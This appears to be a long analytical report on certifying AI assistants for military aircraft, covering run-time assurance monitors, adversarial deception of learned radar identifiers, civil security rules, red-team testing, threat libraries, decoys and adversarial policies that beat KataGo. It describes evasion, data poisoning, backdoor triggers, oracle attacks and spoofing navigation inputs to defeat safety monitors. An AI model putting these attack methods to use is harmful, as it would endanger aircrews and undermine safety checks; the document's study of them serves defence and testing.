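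Learned agents have flown under a similar arrangement on the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16. The aircraft's "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current, an aviation news service. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. The trips date from the late 1990s, and the US Air Force Test Pilot School left them unchanged when it began flying learned agents in late 2022. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, called the agents "completely unproven robots", but the school rated every test as low risk, meaning no riskier than an ordinary F-16 flight.

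These flights were part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. The agents first flew against simulated opponents, and DARPA (2023) acknowledged some differences from the results in simulation. In September 2023 an agent flew against a crewed F-16. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes these as the first such tests in the air. Edwards Air Force Base reports that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, and that the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. This is good evidence that a fixed safety system lets engineers change the rest of the software quickly. However, the final safeguard was a second human in the cockpit, so the flights do not show that an automatic fallback alone would be enough.

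Singletary and colleagues tested a gentler method on the same aircraft in September 2024. Their Guardrails system does not switch abruptly to the fallback. It mixes the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback's command

Here λ = e^(−βh), where h is the aircraft's margin from the edge of the recoverable set and β is a constant the engineers choose. λ is 1 at the edge, and if it is ½ at a margin of 100 metres, it is ⅛ at 300 metres. The fallback is a 180-degree turn at constant height.

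Guardrails completed all 14 test points over five flights. In one test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor of 18,700 feet, but the aircraft stayed between them. In others, the pilot repeatedly banked towards forbidden airspace and Guardrails turned the aircraft away. The force on the aircraft exceeded its limit by fractions of a g, because the real controls respond in a more complicated way than the engineers' model. A human flew every test, but a pilot who deliberately tries to break the limits is a reasonable stand-in for a badly behaved agent.

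Saab's *Split Avionics Works* describes how the Gripen E's avionics software is divided into a flight-critical part, with about 10% of the code, and a tactical part, with the other 90%, so that engineers can add tactical functions without recertifying the flight-critical code. On aircraft that mix the two, even a minor addition often requires recertification because it could affect safety-critical functions, according to Aviation Week's *Adaptable Software At Heart Of Future Gripen*. The partition has also made flight trials easier. The fighter can carry AI software outside military test ranges, and Saab does not need an experimental aircraft to try it, according to ASDNews' *Saab Achieves AI Milestone With Gripen E* (2025).

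A partition provides only part of run-time assurance. When an agent flies the aircraft, as Saab's did in the trials reported in *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials* (Singsit, 2026), its commands have to cross the partition. A command to dive can arrive intact and still be fatal, so the flight-critical side also needs a monitor and a fallback.

### A decoy that breaks no flight limit

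These physical limits do not protect the aircraft from a missile. Suppose a decoy to the north imitates a guidance radar, and the assistant advises the pilot to pass to the south, where a real battery is waiting with its radar switched off. When the battery fires, the fighter is well inside every physical limit, flying level at 6,000 metres, far above its minimum height, and covering 15 kilometres a minute.

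The flight record provides no evidence on this problem. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the X-62A lacks real-world sensors and does not reproduce contested environments or uncooperative adversaries. The X-62A's safety trips have kept learned agents from losing the aircraft, but no enemy was trying to deceive those agents about what was on the ground.

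An engineer could treat missile range as another limit, φ(x) = d − r, where d is the distance to the battery and r is the range of its missiles. Mathematically, this is the same as keeping an aircraft out of forbidden airspace, which Guardrails did successfully. But the monitor would need values for d and r. The silent battery gives the aircraft no signal from which to work out d. The value of r depends on the missile and how the aircraft is flying, so researchers have begun to estimate it with learned models. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) describes work with a Brazilian Air Force simulator, including models that predict the engagement zones of surface-to-air missiles in real time. A monitor that relied on such a model would need the same kind of assurance as the assistant it checks.

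The engineer could avoid the learned model by assuming the longest plausible range for every unidentified radar. An enemy could then close off large areas of sky with cheap transmitters.

Run-time assurance is also less useful for an assistant that advises than for an agent that flies. The radar identifier never moves the controls, and Auto GCAS would protect the pilot from a ground collision whether or not the identifier was on board. A certificate limited to physical behaviour would therefore be equally true of the fighter with or without the identifier.

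Even the physical limits depend partly on the enemy. Singletary and colleagues found that Guardrails began to intervene further from the altitude floor than they wanted. This matters little on a test range, but in combat fighters fly low to stay below the horizon of enemy radars. Raising the lowest usable height from 100 metres to 300 extends a ground radar's line of sight to the fighter from about 40 kilometres to about 70.

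### Attacks on the fallback's inputs

A monitor that predicts collisions with terrain needs the aircraft's position and the height of the ground around it. If the position comes from satellite navigation, an enemy can jam the signals or send false ones. Jamming is the easier problem because the receiver can detect the loss of signal, whereas false signals can look normal.

If the enemy shifts the computed position by two kilometres over ground that rises one metre in every five, the monitor reads the terrain height from the wrong part of its map, with an error of 400 metres. This uses up both the 300-metre minimum and the 100-metre margin in the earlier example, so the fallback takes over too late to avoid the ground.

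The ASTM practice provides some protection against bad data by restricting its fallback to data that the input manager has validated. The input manager checks that values are within their permitted ranges and compares independent measurements, using known models of how they should behave. It may also combine data from several sensors or use voting among them. However, ASTM's examples of bad data are faults, such as a compass heading above 360 degrees or a corrupted message. An enemy can choose false values that pass a range check and shift them slowly.

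A cross-check with inertial navigation would catch many such attacks. Inertial navigation works out position from the aircraft's own accelerations and rotations, so the enemy cannot jam it. But its error grows by about a nautical mile (1.85 kilometres) an hour in a typical aircraft system. After a little more than an hour without a correction, the cross-check could no longer rule out the two-kilometre error.

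The aircraft can find its position without satellites by measuring its height above the ground with a radar altimeter and matching the readings to its terrain map. This works badly over flat ground, but a position error there hardly changes the terrain height read from the map. The stored map is safe from jamming, though someone could tamper with it before the flight, and it may omit a new mast. On the Gripen E, engineers would also have to decide which side of the partition supplies the position, since Saab's *Innovations built to last* counts navigation systems among the mission functions.

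The enemy can also change the aircraft by damaging it. If damage limits the fallback's pull to three times the force of gravity, recovery from the 60° dive takes 1,638 metres of altitude instead of 967, so a fallback that takes over at 1,367 metres hits the ground. Hobbs and colleagues note that guarantees derived from a model no longer hold when the real system departs from it significantly. But a monitor that simulates the recovery during flight can adapt if its software detects the damage and updates the simulation with the aircraft's new limits.

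### The defenders' reply

Defenders of a divided domain can accept that physical limits do not stop missiles. Authorities do not certify that human pilots will never fall for a decoy. Air forces treat that possibility as a risk of combat and reduce it with intelligence, training and tactics. On this view, a learned assistant should not need a safety guarantee that nobody has ever been able to give for the pilot it advises.

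The bound also protects against some effects of deception. If a decoy causes the assistant to report an incoming missile while the fighter is flying low, the assistant may recommend a hard turn and a dive. The enemy could then make the fighter crash without hitting it. A working ground-collision system prevents the crash, even though the assistant's identification was wrong and nobody anticipated the decoy.

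The fallback has far fewer inputs for the enemy to attack than the radar identifier, and physics constrains them more tightly. A fighter cannot jump two kilometres sideways between two measurements, whereas a radar can change its pulse interval from one pulse to the next. Engineers can therefore realistically hope to verify position and height in combat, as long as they test the input checks against deliberate deception as well as faults.

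This reply justifies certifying physical behaviour separately, most strongly for agents that fly the aircraft. The case is much weaker for a radar identifier, because its most dangerous mistakes happen within the flight limits. Before relying on one, an air force would still want to know how often decoys fool it, and tests of dives and altitude floors don't measure that.

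## The case for testing against an opponent instead of fixing a domain

An air force that wants to know how often decoys fool a radar identifier can test it with decoys built by skilled people. The argument for relying mainly on such tests, instead of a written domain, is that the conditions an enemy chooses do not form a domain. Engineers can measure how often fog covers an airport and base their tests on that, but an enemy's choices have no fixed frequency.

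Suppose the radar identifier errs on 40% of recordings in which the pulses of two radars overlap, and on 1.6% of all others. Overlaps make up 1% of the test set. If each kind of signal i has a share pᵢ and an error rate eᵢ, the average error is

Σ pᵢeᵢ = 0.01 × 40% + 0.99 × 1.6% ≈ 2%

An enemy who places radars in pairs, so that their pulses nearly always overlap, pushes the error rate towards 40%. Every signal is still inside the ODD, and the training data include similar ones. The enemy controls how common each kind of signal is, so the average error rate means little. The largest eᵢ, the error rate on the worst kind of signal, is the figure that matters.

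The developer could report an error rate for each kind of signal, as a supporter of the written domain might propose, but only for kinds that someone has thought to count separately, such as overlapping pulses. Errors on other kinds stay hidden in the average, and testers hired to break the system are more likely to find them than the people trying to finish it.

### Faults and attacks in the civil rules

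Civil aviation already separates natural variation from deliberate attack. EASA deals with natural variation through the ODD and the safety assessment. The developer measures the model's performance, adds a margin for how well it generalises, and converts the result into a probability of failure. The developer also studies where errors cluster in the ODD and restricts or redesigns the system there.

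Deliberate attacks go to a separate information security assessment, for which EASA describes three kinds:

- **Evasion:** The attacker finds small changes to the model's inputs that change its output greatly. An enemy might shift a guidance radar's pulse interval by a few microseconds so that the identifier takes it for a weather radar.
- **Poisoning:** The attacker alters data to push the model's behaviour in a chosen direction, for instance by relabelling some of the training recordings.
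- **Oracle attacks:** The attacker feeds the model crafted inputs and observes its outputs, often to prepare one of the other attacks. An enemy could switch on different transmitters near a border and watch which ones make a fighter turn away.

The two assessments also measure risk differently. Safety engineers need a probability. Under EASA's *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020), security engineers combine the severity of an attack's consequences with the difficulty of carrying it out. They identify what an attacker could target and by what paths, add protection, and repeat the assessment until the remaining risk is acceptable. They check the protection by analysis, robustness tests and reviews, and "when necessary" by tests from the perspective of a potential adversary. Once the product is in service, they should also assess threats they did not foresee.

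EASA is less confident about attacks than about weather. In its machine learning guidance, it acknowledges that no commonly recognised protection has proved effective in all cases, and that a learned system's protection may degrade faster than standard aviation technology's. It therefore wants systems to fail safely under new and unforeseen attacks. If the enemy deliberately chooses most of what a fighter meets in combat, the security assessment looks like the better model for the whole assistant.

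### The gap between the two assessments

A false radar signal fits neither assessment well. AMC 20-42 applies to "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction" but leaves the definition to industry documents. EASA's *Comment-Response Document 2019-01* (2020) refers a commenter to ED-202A, a security standard from the industry body EUROCAE. According to GlobalSpec's listing, the scope of ED-202 excludes "physical attacks or electromagnetic jamming". The companion document that AMC 20-42 also accepts, RTCA's *Airworthiness Security Methods and Considerations* (2018), covers forged data but excludes "electromagnetic disturbance". ED-202A very probably has the same exclusion, since these documents belong to one family. Its successor ED-202B, EUROCAE's *Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (2024), also deals with intentional unauthorised electronic interaction.

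FAA's *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024), a proposed US rule meant to harmonise with EASA's, also leaves out jamming. The FAA had not sent a final version for approval by June 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2026). A separate FAA rule covers strong radio fields, but as a hazard to electrical and electronic systems, and a decoy's pulses don't damage equipment.

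| What the enemy does | Safety assessment and ODD | Information security assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks into a contractor's network and alters training recordings | Data checks may catch it | Covers it as poisoning |
| Sends forged satellite navigation data | Cross-checks may catch it as a fault | Probably covers it as forged data |
| Floods the receivers with noise | Treats strong fields as a hazard to equipment | Excludes it as jamming |
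| Copies a known radar's pulses with a decoy | Sees an ordinary input | Unclear: forged data or electromagnetic disturbance |
| Switches on a new radar | Has a gap in the ODD or the data | Does not cover it, as the enemy is only using its own radar |

The gap is partly in the wording. An authority could count a decoy's pulses as forged data, and the FAA already lists satellite navigation data among the sources of vulnerability. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material* (2023) defines the interaction more broadly, as deliberate electronic activity without permission that aims, for example, to disrupt normal operations. It has no exception for jamming, but it covers how organisations manage information security, not how they design aircraft. Permission is also a poor test for a radar receiver, which is built to pick up whatever anyone transmits.

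Under EASA's description of evasion, a slightly altered pulse train could come back into the security assessment, but an exact copy of a known radar's pulses could not, because nothing in it has been altered.

A military authority that adopted both civil assessments would have this gap too, unless it deleted the exclusion. If it did, it would have to decide whether to rate a decoy by its probability or by how hard it is to build. Nobody has a sound way to estimate the probability, but engineers can find out how hard a decoy is to build by trying to build one.

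### Opponents as testers

The US Air Force has traditionally tested aircraft in two phases. Developmental tests check that the aircraft is safe and meets its technical specification. Representative crews then fly it in operational tests, in conditions as close to combat as possible. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter of a report to the Air Force, concludes that this sequence fails for AI. Its expert committee considers it "a certainty" that a deployed model will meet conditions absent from its training data and behave in unanticipated ways.

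The committee wants testing and retraining to continue throughout a model's service. Aircraft would have to record their sensor data and return it in a usable form, and units at forward bases might have to retrain and retest models themselves when communications are poor. In 2023 the committee found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for integrating and sustaining AI.

The National Academies chapter *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) notes that an enemy who cannot break into a network can still use camouflage, concealment and deception to mislead a model or contaminate its training data. It therefore recommends research with red teams, groups that play the enemy. One scenario would limit the team to deception from outside, and another would let it try to breach the software first. Developers could train the model on the weaknesses the team finds,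 and testers could check whether the training worked.

For the radar identifier, a red team might take programmable transmitters to a test range and try to get a guidance radar classified as harmless. The team would not know the model's parameters, but it could watch how the aircraft responds. After each round, the developer would retrain the model and the team would look for a new way to fool it. A pilot should take part, because the enemy's aim is to change what the pilot does. The National Academies found that the effect of such attacks on people working with AI was not well understood.

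DARPA has funded work on both defence and attack. Its GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) sought defences against broad classes of attack instead of a single known one. SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) aims to build a red team for AI-enabled battlefield systems, which is closer to what the committee recommended.

The committee also found reasons for caution. Much of the published research assumes that the attacker has unimpeded access to the model, which ordinary military protections should prevent. The committee thinks conventional software breaches may often be the greater danger. Researchers also tend to measure attacks on benchmark data sets that represent operations poorly. However, an attack developed on an accessible model sometimes works on a protected one, so keeping the model secret is not a complete defence.

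### What American policy requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) includes enemy action in its testing policy. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, including armed aircraft with a crew. In the passage the National Academies quote, the Pentagon's director of operational testing evaluates whether the systems that office oversees have met rigorous standards in realistic conditions, "including potential adversary action". The aim is "sufficient confidence" that the probability and consequences of failures are as low as possible, a more modest goal than proof over a fixed domain.

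The 2012 version of the directive listed software coding errors and enemy cyber attacks together as causes of failure, the Federation of American Scientists reported. That suits combat better than the civil practice of separating them, since the pilot faces the same missile whether a programming mistake or an enemy caused the wrong identification. However, the directive does not bind the air forces that fly the Rafale and Gripen. Even on an American fighter, it is less relevant to an assistant that only advises the pilot to turn away than to one that helps select a target.

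On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The memorandum aimed partly to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. A week later Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary with concerns about any revision that compresses testing. The update was still pending when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* appeared in July. A yearly review would help keep the policy current with new attacks, but a shorter test period would give red teams less time to find them.

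### Limits that crews can reset

After red teams find weaknesses, someone has to tell pilots when not to rely on the assistant. *A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026), an article for War on the Rocks, proposes a manual for supervising software agents that applies to every aircraft using the same control software. Greg Search is a US Air Force test pilot and was the service's first to operate a Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an uncrewed jet designed to work with crewed ones. He thinks written ODDs can help classify the agents' tasks, but he would give combat aircrew the final say "as technology and adversary environments evolve".

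Search's argument is largely about speed. Suppose one corner of a patrol area becomes unavailable. A human pilot adjusts the route easily, but an agent may respond unexpectedly, such as by cutting across the area to cover more ground. Under current guidance, Search argues, this would lead to a change at Air Force level, an amendment to the aircraft's manual, or no fix at all. With a shared manual, crews could judge the behaviour once and pass the update to every fleet.

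The manual would rate each task by its difficulty for the agent, which may differ greatly from its difficulty for a person. Simulators would help map how reliable the agent is at different tasks, and crews would have to consider whether the sensor data in training resembled the data in live missions. The rating would also depend on how much attention the operator can spare. A pilot flying at maximum speed to intercept an enemy may be able to send a command only once every five minutes.

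A squadron could apply the same method to the radar identifier. If intelligence officers learn at noon that a missile battery has a new signal near 9 gigahertz, the squadron could tell its pilots that afternoon to disregard any "harmless" result for a signal near that frequency. It could lift the restriction after the developer retrains the model, a red team attacks it again, and a commander formally accepts the remaining risk.

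Search's proposal concerns uncrewed aircraft, and part of it transfers poorly to a cockpit assistant. He wants operators to expect surprising behaviour and judge it on its merits. When an agent made an inappropriate turn during one of his test flights, he could see the turn and command a safe heading. A pilot who sees an unexpected radar identification usually has no independent way to judge it in the few seconds available.

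The proposal also resembles an ODD. Search recommends that crews compare the inputs they expect that day with those the agent has trained on. This is a check against a domain, but a squadron makes it before each mission and can change the limits without waiting for a certification authority. The proposal therefore differs from the civil method mostly in who sets the limits and how quickly they can change them.

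### How much a passed test proves

A red team can try only some of the enemy's possible tricks. Suppose there are 1,000, of which five would fool the identifier. A team that tries 100 at random has about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of missing all five, so a vulnerable assistant would pass more often than not. A good team does better than random because it learns from each attempt. But the enemy also learns, needs only one trick that works, and may have years to find it.

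Running more test attacks does not remove the problem. If 300 independent attacks all fail, testers can conclude with 99% confidence that at most about 1.5% of attacks of that sort would succeed. As with any test set, the result holds only for attacks from the same source as the samples, and the enemy's attacks come from a different source. The National Academies similarly found that defences trained on known attacks are not effective against novel ones.

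A fixed domain supports a stronger claim than red-team testing does, because test recordings can represent the whole domain. Advocates of red teams can reply that the enemy will not follow the distribution this claim covers. A weaker claim about deliberate deception may be more useful to a pilot, if the air force records how hard the red team tried to deceive the system.

Suppose three engineers with two transmitters and no access to the model took six weeks to disguise a guidance radar. The air force would then know that a similarly equipped enemy could do it in about the same time. AMC 20-42 uses this kind of difficulty rating. If the engineers had failed, the air force would know much less, because a fourth engineer or a seventh week might have been enough.

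Fixing the weaknesses has a cost too. The National Academies found that performance often falls as robustness to attack improves, and that researchers do not understand the trade-off even on benchmark data. Suppose the original identifier is right about 98% of ordinary signals and 40% of deceptive ones, while a retrained version manages 95% and 70%. If q is the share of signals that are deceptive, the retrained version is better overall when

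0.95(1 − q) + 0.70q > 0.98(1 − q) + 0.40q

This holds when q is above about 9%. Choosing between the two versions therefore requires an estimate of how often the enemy will use deception, the kind of assumption that testing against an opponent was supposed to avoid. The air force could instead choose the version with the better worst case, but its pilots would then accept more mistakes on days when nobody is trying to deceive them.

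The National Academies warn that frequent retraining also gives the enemy more chances to poison the data. Some poisoned recordings create a backdoor, a hidden flaw that appears only when the enemy sends a particular trigger, and testers cannot try every trigger. The National Academies' committee suggests considering "battle reserve" models, presumably versions held back for wartime so that the enemy cannot study them beforehand. This would make oracle attacks harder, but the wartime version would have had less use in ordinary flying.

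Red teams still need a written account of conditions. An attack that fails over land at 6,000 metres may succeed over the sea at 100 metres, where the receivers pick up different reflections and fewer radars. A squadron cannot tell whether a result applies to tomorrow's mission unless the team records where it flew, which frequencies it used and how many decoys it had. Much of that record would list the same parameters as an ODD, but it would describe the conditions in which people have tried to break the assistant.

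## Can an enemy's emitters, decoys and tactics be listed in advance?

Supporters of the three approaches disagree first about how much of an enemy's behaviour can be listed before a war. A domain that lists radars and decoys is useful only if the list stays roughly accurate in combat. People who would certify only physical limits, or rely mainly on red teams, expect the list to go out of date or miss what matters.

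Only a measurement outside the ranges, such as a radar frequency of 19 gigahertz, breaks a written limit. An enemy who can guess the ranges is more likely to send unfamiliar or misleading signals that stay inside them.

### How a receiver matches pulses to a library

Air forces have kept lists of enemy radars, known as threat libraries, for decades. *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues, 2023), a study by the research organisation RAND for the US Air Force, describes identification as a "memory game". A receiver scans the radio bands for bursts of power and reduces each burst to numbers, such as its frequency, length and repetition rate. It then compares these with the threat library. A clear match identifies the radar, and the receiver records signals that match only partly or not at all for analysts to study later. Early receivers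 measured a handful of parameters, while modern ones may record hundreds.

In a simplified version, the library entry for radar j gives a central value mᵢⱼ and a tolerance tᵢⱼ for each parameter i. The mismatch between a pulse train x and that entry is

dⱼ(x) = maxᵢ |xᵢ − mᵢⱼ| / tᵢⱼ

and the radar matches if dⱼ(x) is at most 1. Suppose a guidance radar's entry is 9 ± 0.1 gigahertz, with pulses of 1 ± 0.1 microseconds at intervals of 800 ± 10 microseconds. A signal at 9.05 gigahertz, with pulses of 1.02 microseconds every 805 microseconds, scores 0.5 and matches. If the enemy shortens the interval to 600 microseconds, the score jumps to 20 and the match fails, although the radar and its missiles are the same as before.

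When a signal matches nothing on the list, the receiver reports it as unknown, which at least warns the pilot. A learned model that must choose from a list names a known radar instead. *US Air Force grapples with vexing problem of AI spoofing* (Reim, 2020) quotes Will Roper, then the US Air Force's head of acquisition, as saying that such software lacks "the wherewithal to know that its choice is shallow or forced". The list itself offers no protection against a forced choice, though other software might catch it.

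Vedula and colleagues point out that a threat library can represent only threats within the domain for which engineers designed the library and the code that reads it. If the format holds one pulse interval for each radar, for example, nobody can enter a radar that varies its interval at random until programmers change the code. Because code changes take so long, the people who write the data sometimes add workarounds that trick the receiver into responding correctly, and these can make later changes to the code harder.

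Correctly matching a signal to a radar type in the library may not settle whether the radar is hostile. The Department of the Air Force's *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (2021), the manual for keeping the library up to date, requires it to include friendly, foreign and commercial emitters. The manual also has a category for American systems sold to other countries, so either side may be using the same type of radar.

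### Reserve modes and software-defined radars

Matching signals against a stored list worked well when a radar's circuits fixed its pulses. Britain's Chain Home, which became the first operational military radar in 1938, sent 25 pulses a second because engineers had wired it to do so. Most later radars changed their signals slowly, over decades. In a software-defined radar, programs shape the pulses. Vedula and colleagues warn that such radars can generate waveforms nobody has seen before and switch rapidly between them. Others spread their energy so thinly that a receiver may not detect them, or use signals that resemble commercial communications.

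Armed forces have also long kept some settings in reserve. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 10-703*, an older version of the manual, cites a 1987 American plan for putting wartime reserve modes into practice and a 1990 policy on them. *JP 3-13.1*, the US joint doctrine on electronic warfare, was responsible for the term's official definition. An air force with such a policy has to assume that its enemies have one too.

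American pilots may have encountered a Russian reserve mode in 2022, when F-35s flew from Germany between February and May to map air defences along NATO's eastern flank. Defense News' *The US Air Force sent F-35s to defend NATO* (2023) quotes their wing commander, Colonel Craig Andrle, on a Russian SA-20 missile system. Andrle knew what it was, and intelligence agreed, but the aircraft did not identify it because it was "potentially" in a reserve mode "that we haven't seen before". The F-35 flagged the object, and personnel updated the data and loaded them back into the jet. Andrle did not say how long this took. The case supports both sides, because nobody had listed the signal in advance but people could add it once an aircraft had detected it.

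An air force could try to list everything a radar might transmit, instead of what it has transmitted so far. If the radar's software offers 100 frequencies, 20 pulse lengths and 50 intervals between pulses, the radar has 100,000 settings. Nobody could record them all, but one library entry with wide ranges would cover them. That entry would also match many other radars in the same band, including civil ones, and pilots would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

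Some properties of a radar are much harder to change. The width of its beam, in degrees, is roughly 70λ/D, where λ is the wavelength and D is the width of the antenna. At 9 gigahertz the wavelength is 3.3 centimetres, so an antenna two metres wide produces a beam of about 1.2 degrees. A software update cannot make that beam ten times narrower, because that would require an antenna 20 metres wide. The hardware also limits the transmitter's maximum power and the band in which the antenna works. Intelligence officers can estimate some of these properties from photographs, before they have recorded any pulses in wartime.

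### How long an update takes

American reprogramming centres, which write the library data, officially aim to release an emergency change within 24 hours and an urgent one within 72, depending on complexity. During an emergency they work around the clock, and the Department of the Air Force lets them send out new data before checking that it works with the ground equipment that loads and tests it. The 24 and 72 hours start only once someone has validated the change, so they exclude the time needed to notice and understand the new signal.

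For their 2021 research, Vedula and colleagues asked the people responsible for each step how long it takes. The main steps for new library data were as follows.

| Step | Best case | Typical case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the signal | 24 hours | Days to months | Years |
| Analyse it | Real time to 1 hour | 1–4 days | 3 months |
| Assemble intelligence on the radar | Days | 1 month | 6 months |
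| Write the new data | Within 1 week | 6 months | The intelligence never turns up |
| Load the data onto aircraft | 48 hours | 72 hours | 18 months, or never |

Experts told the team that even an urgent update for one known threat took weeks or months at best, and that a change to the aircraft's flight software could take nearly two years. Recording the enemy's signals is the least predictable step because the enemy decides when to transmit. Many other steps rely on a few specialists and computers, so when one step speeds up, work backs up at the next.

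A full set of data for a new aircraft takes longer still. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, reported in 2017 that the F-35's reprogramming laboratory would need 12 to 15 months to deliver a fully verified set for the aircraft's operational tests. The laboratory had cumbersome software and outdated or incomplete hardware. In its report for 2020, DOT&E described some of the planned replacements as "already late to need". The 12-to-15-month estimate is several years old and covers a complete set of files rather than an update for one changed radar, so it is a poor guide to how long an emergency update would take today.

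How much the delay matters depends on how often the enemy changes the radar. Suppose the enemy changes it every C days, each change makes the old entry useless, and the air force needs U days to replace the entry. The entry is then correct for a fraction 1 − U/C of the time, or never if U is larger than C.

| Time to update | Enemy changes the radar every | Entry is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 365 days | 51% of the time |
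| 30 days | 365 days | 92% of the time |
| 30 days | 60 days | 50% of the time |
| 3 days | 30 days | 90% of the time |
| 3 days | 1 day | Never |

An air force that can meet the 72-hour goal from the first encounter would therefore cope well with monthly changes but fail against a radar that changes during a mission. Vedula and colleagues conclude that updates have to take seconds to minutes against the most adaptable radars. The US Air Force has been working towards a less demanding target. According to Defense Daily's report on the service's 2024 budget, the Air Force planned a system to improve reprogramming before an aircraft's "next sortie", or flight.

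The RAND team's long-term answer is cognitive electronic warfare, in which learned software adapts to new signals during the flight. This would fix the delay, but an assistant that retrained itself over enemy territory would no longer be the model the authority had examined, and the enemy could poison its training data.

Even the fastest update comes too late for the first crew to meet a reserve mode, and the surprise may already have had its effect by the time the air force has a recording.

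### Decoys that look right

Decoys are easier to list than reserve modes because armies have used many of the same kinds for generations, but knowing that they exist doesn't always help pilots avoid them. During NATO's air campaign over Kosovo in 1999, Yugoslav forces set out dummy guns made from logs and old truck wheels, and some pilots bombed dummy tanks even though they knew about such decoys. In September 1999, NATO said its aircraft had hit 93 tanks, 153 armoured personnel carriers and 389 guns and mortars. Newsweek reported in May 2000 that an earlier US Air Force investigation had found only 14 tanks, 18 carriers and 20 guns destroyed. NATO stood by its higher figures, and the gap can't be read as a count of decoys, since crews can also miss and an army can tow away its wrecks.

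Decoys can also fly. *Adversarial AI Concerns in Air Warfare Platforms* (Singh, 2025) describes the American Miniature Air-Launched Decoy, which gives enemy radars the return of a much larger or different aircraft, such as a B-52 bomber. An enemy with similar decoys could fill a fighter's radar display with false aircraft. The radar's measurements of these decoys would all fall within the limits for real aircraft, because decoys are designed to imitate them.

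The radar identifier's written domain allows up to five decoys for each real radar. At that limit, five signals in six are false, and if the decoys copy the pulses perfectly, nothing in the pulses distinguishes them from the real one. An identifier that labelled every signal a decoy would be right 83% of the time but would miss every missile battery. One that labelled every signal real would be wrong 83% of the time, and the pilot would avoid five harmless places for every dangerous one. Including decoys in the domain reveals this problem, but training on pulses cannot solve it.

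More sensors might help. Bruce Draper of DARPA, who led the GARD programme, told Reim about combining classifiers that use different kinds of data, such as camera images and radar. A cheap transmitter that imitates a guidance radar has no launcher beside it, and an infrared camera might show that. The enemy would then have to build a dummy launcher and perhaps heat it. Each extra sensor makes a convincing decoy more expensive, which limits how many the enemy can afford.

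Some deceptions hide a real object instead of adding a false one. Satellite images from 2023 showed Russian bombers with car tyres laid over their wings. Observers first suggested that the tyres might protect the aircraft from small drones. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising an aeroplane with tyres on its wings. A person looking at the same picture sees a bomber covered in tyres. Draper said of AI systems in 2020 that "what spoofs them is different from what spoofs us". Moore gave no error rates, and the Russian air force may have intended the tyres both to protect against drones and to confuse computer vision.

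The tyres would be hard to list in advance because no obvious parameter covers them. The light, the angle and the type of aircraft can all be within range. Kaakai and colleagues would call the image a novelty. Engineers can add "objects on the wings" to the domain only after somebody has thought of it, and a developer who then trains on images of tyres still has no images of painted shadows or netting.

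Singh reports a RAND finding that attacks designed to deceive a particular model are less of a risk than academic research suggests, because they need intimate knowledge of the model and are operationally infeasible to design and deploy. This is reassuring about finely tuned disturbances, such as a pattern calculated to exploit one network, but less so about tyres and copied radar pulses, which need no access to the model. Singh adds that an enemy who captures an aircraft lost in war may recover the model and data stored on board.

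### Operation Bolo

On 2 January 1967 the US Air Force deceived North Vietnam's air defences without showing them anything new. F-105 fighter-bombers had been flying regular routes to their targets, and North Vietnamese MiG-21 fighters had learned to intercept them. Colonel Robin Olds led a force of F-4 fighters along those routes at the F-105s' heights and speeds, with their radio call signs and the jamming pods they normally carried. The MiG pilots came up through the clouds expecting heavily loaded bombers and met fighters armed for air combat. The US Air Force credited its crews with shooting down seven MiG-21s and lost no aircraft.

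The North Vietnamese could have trained an identifier on the jamming, routes and radio calls from dozens of earlier raids, and it would have given excellent results when tested on those recordings. The signals that day matched those on record in every respect, but it was a mistake to infer that they came from F-105s just because only F-105s had produced them before.

The defenders could have added false F-105s to a list afterwards, but that entry would not have covered the ruse four days later, when two F-4s imitated a lone reconnaissance aircraft and shot down two more MiGs. A broader entry, such as "any aircraft may be imitating another", would have covered both ruses but would not have helped the pilots decide which aircraft to attack. It would also have done harm, because interceptors that hang back for fear of fighters let real bombers through.

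The same reasoning applies to a missile battery that relies on a distant search radar for tracking. The statement "this radar does not guide missiles" may have been true in every recorded engagement, but once the enemy uses the radar this way, the same signal can indicate a missile threat.

### Unfamiliar tactics in the game of Go

The best measurements of how unfamiliar tactics affect a strong learned system come from the board game Go. KataGo learned by playing against itself and plays far better than any human professional. It was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers first attacked it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to beat it. These adversaries could make only legal moves. They played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learned from their own side of each game, and could query the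 copy to predict its replies. An enemy would also face a frozen model under EASA's scheme, since the approved model does not change in service.

Their first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without searching future moves. The team blocked the trick with a fixed rule and trained another adversary, which lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. This adversary won 1,007 of 1,052 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. It still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million.

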